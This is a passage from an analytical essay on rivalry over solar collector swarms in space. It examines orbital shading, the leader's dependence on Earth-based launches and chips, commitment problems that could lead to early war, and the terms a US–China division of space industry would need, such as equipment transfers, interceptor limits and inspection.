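Stone's other mechanism is shading a rival's collectors from an orbit closer to the Sun. The rival could then move closer still, and both could keep doing this until the heat became unmanageable. He concludes that whoever had the best collector design might win, which makes it less likely that several powers would share the Sun's energy.

Moving closer to the Sun greatly reduces the area a collector needs, because sunlight is 16 times as strong at a quarter of Earth's distance. But a dark panel with no extra cooling would reach about 58 °C at Earth's distance, 390 °C at a quarter of it and 770 °C at a tenth, which is hot enough to melt aluminium. Ordinary solar cells would stop working at much lower temperatures.

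Shading a rival is also much harder than getting in front of it. Objects closer to the Sun orbit faster, so a collector doesn't stay in line with its target. Because the Sun is so wide, a collector one kilometre across at Mercury's distance casts a full shadow only about 40 kilometres long. Beyond that, it dims the light only slightly. If the leader's collectors cover 1% of the sky as seen from the Sun, they block on average 1% of the light reaching anyone farther out.

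The leader could do better by shading only one narrow ring of a rival's collectors. To black out the ring from half its distance from the Sun, the leader would need a band about 700,000 kilometres high all the way around the Sun. That band would intercept only 0.5% of the Sun's light, but this is about 90 billion times as much energy as people use today. A country that could build it would already be far ahead. The rival could tilt its orbits to get most of its collectors out of the shadow, or attack the band, which would be thin and hard to defend.

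Shading might therefore help a power stay dominant, but it couldn't make a power dominant. It matters more because it gives two roughly equal swarm builders a reason to agree on orbits in advance.

### What the leader can't take with it

For years after the first factory reached the Moon, most of what the leader needed would still be on Earth. Most American launches depend on SpaceX, and CSET considers such concentration a national security risk. The company launches from a few coastal sites, which a rival could threaten without a space programme of its own. An accident or a workers' strike could also stop launches for a while.

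Imported parts are another weakness. A lunar industry cut off from Earth's chip factories would keep running for a time, but it couldn't grow. If its chips failed at 9% a year, the rate Forethought uses for orbital data centres, half would have failed after about seven years. The leader could reduce this weakness by stockpiling chips on the Moon.

Ground stations are easier to protect, because the leader can put them on its own territory. Foreign governments could refuse to license receivers or to buy the computation, but that would mainly deprive the leader of customers.

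The leader would also have more satellites to lose than anyone else. In *Space war looms*, Novelly (2026) warns that fighting in space would disrupt the satellites behind financial transactions and ship navigation, and that America is unprepared for it. Moorhouse finds that debris is a poor way for a leader to keep others out, but a country with little in orbit could threaten to use it against the leader. He worries more about this kind of blackmail than about debris blocking access to space.

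Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* that endurance would decide a war in space, with the advantage going to the country whose industry can keep launching replacements through a long fight. That favours a leader with cheap rockets, as long as its launch sites survive. But its people and cities would remain exposed to attack, and they would be its most important vulnerability until its industry in space could do without Earth.

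### Acting early

McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas of RAND complain in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that military planners often claim a first-mover advantage without saying what they mean by "first mover". The term could mean the first to build or the first to attack, and in the case of space industry, building first could provoke a rival to attack.

Suppose a rival thinks it has a 40% chance of winning a war now but only a 5% chance in five years, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 15% of everything at stake by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.40 − 0.15 = 25% to the rival. If it waits, it may have to accept 5% or less. The leader can expect 0.60 − 0.15 = 45% from a war now, so both sides would prefer any settlement that gave the rival between 25% and 55%. But the leader will be able to break the settlement in five years, and the rival knows it. Political scientists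 call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war even when both sides would prefer a settlement.

Nuclear weapons would raise the losses from war far above 15%, which is the best reason to expect that rivals would not attack. Short of war, they could cut off chips and machine tools, sabotage equipment or threaten satellites. The RAND simulation of AI leads suggests that such measures work badly once the leader is far ahead, so rivals would have to use them early, while the evidence was still ambiguous, and might attack a project that would never have threatened them.

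Slow growth would reduce this danger. If the leader's industry doubled every five years, rivals would have time to watch, copy and negotiate. If it doubled every month, a government that spent six months deciding what to do would face an industry 64 times as large.

### What a division would need

Parrack and Davidson think this could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. Such a bargain would hold only if the weaker side believed its share would be safe after it lost the power to take that share by force.

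A promise of 30% of future output wouldn't be enough, because the leader could stop delivering it. It would be safer to give the rival 30% of the equipment at the start, with the same designs and the same access to launches. If both industries then doubled at the same rate, the shares would stay at 30% and 70% without further transfers, and the rival would have machines of its own to defend. The leader would have to give up its technical secrets, which is a major sacrifice, but not obviously worse than a war.

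Each side would also have to keep its ability to retaliate, so a deal on space would need limits on interceptors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 200 interceptors each, at no more than two sites, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Interceptors in orbit would be harder to limit than those on the ground, because satellites built for other purposes can also ram targets.

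Inspection would be easiest before launch. Moorhouse thinks inspectors could fairly easily detect thousands of tonnes of debris in rocket cargoes, and the same inspectors could count seed factories. They would lose track once the factories began to copy themselves, unless they could also visit the sites or put monitoring equipment in the machines. The distances in space make monitoring harder still, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* starts from the problem that they would also leave a central government barely able to enforce contracts and property rights.

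Countries other than the United States and China would have their own objections. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that without clear rules, space could become weaponized and nobody would be guaranteed access. It notes that France already plans "bodyguard satellites" armed with lasers. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could leave other countries worse off, because the two powers best able to stop each other from closing off space would have little reason to do so.
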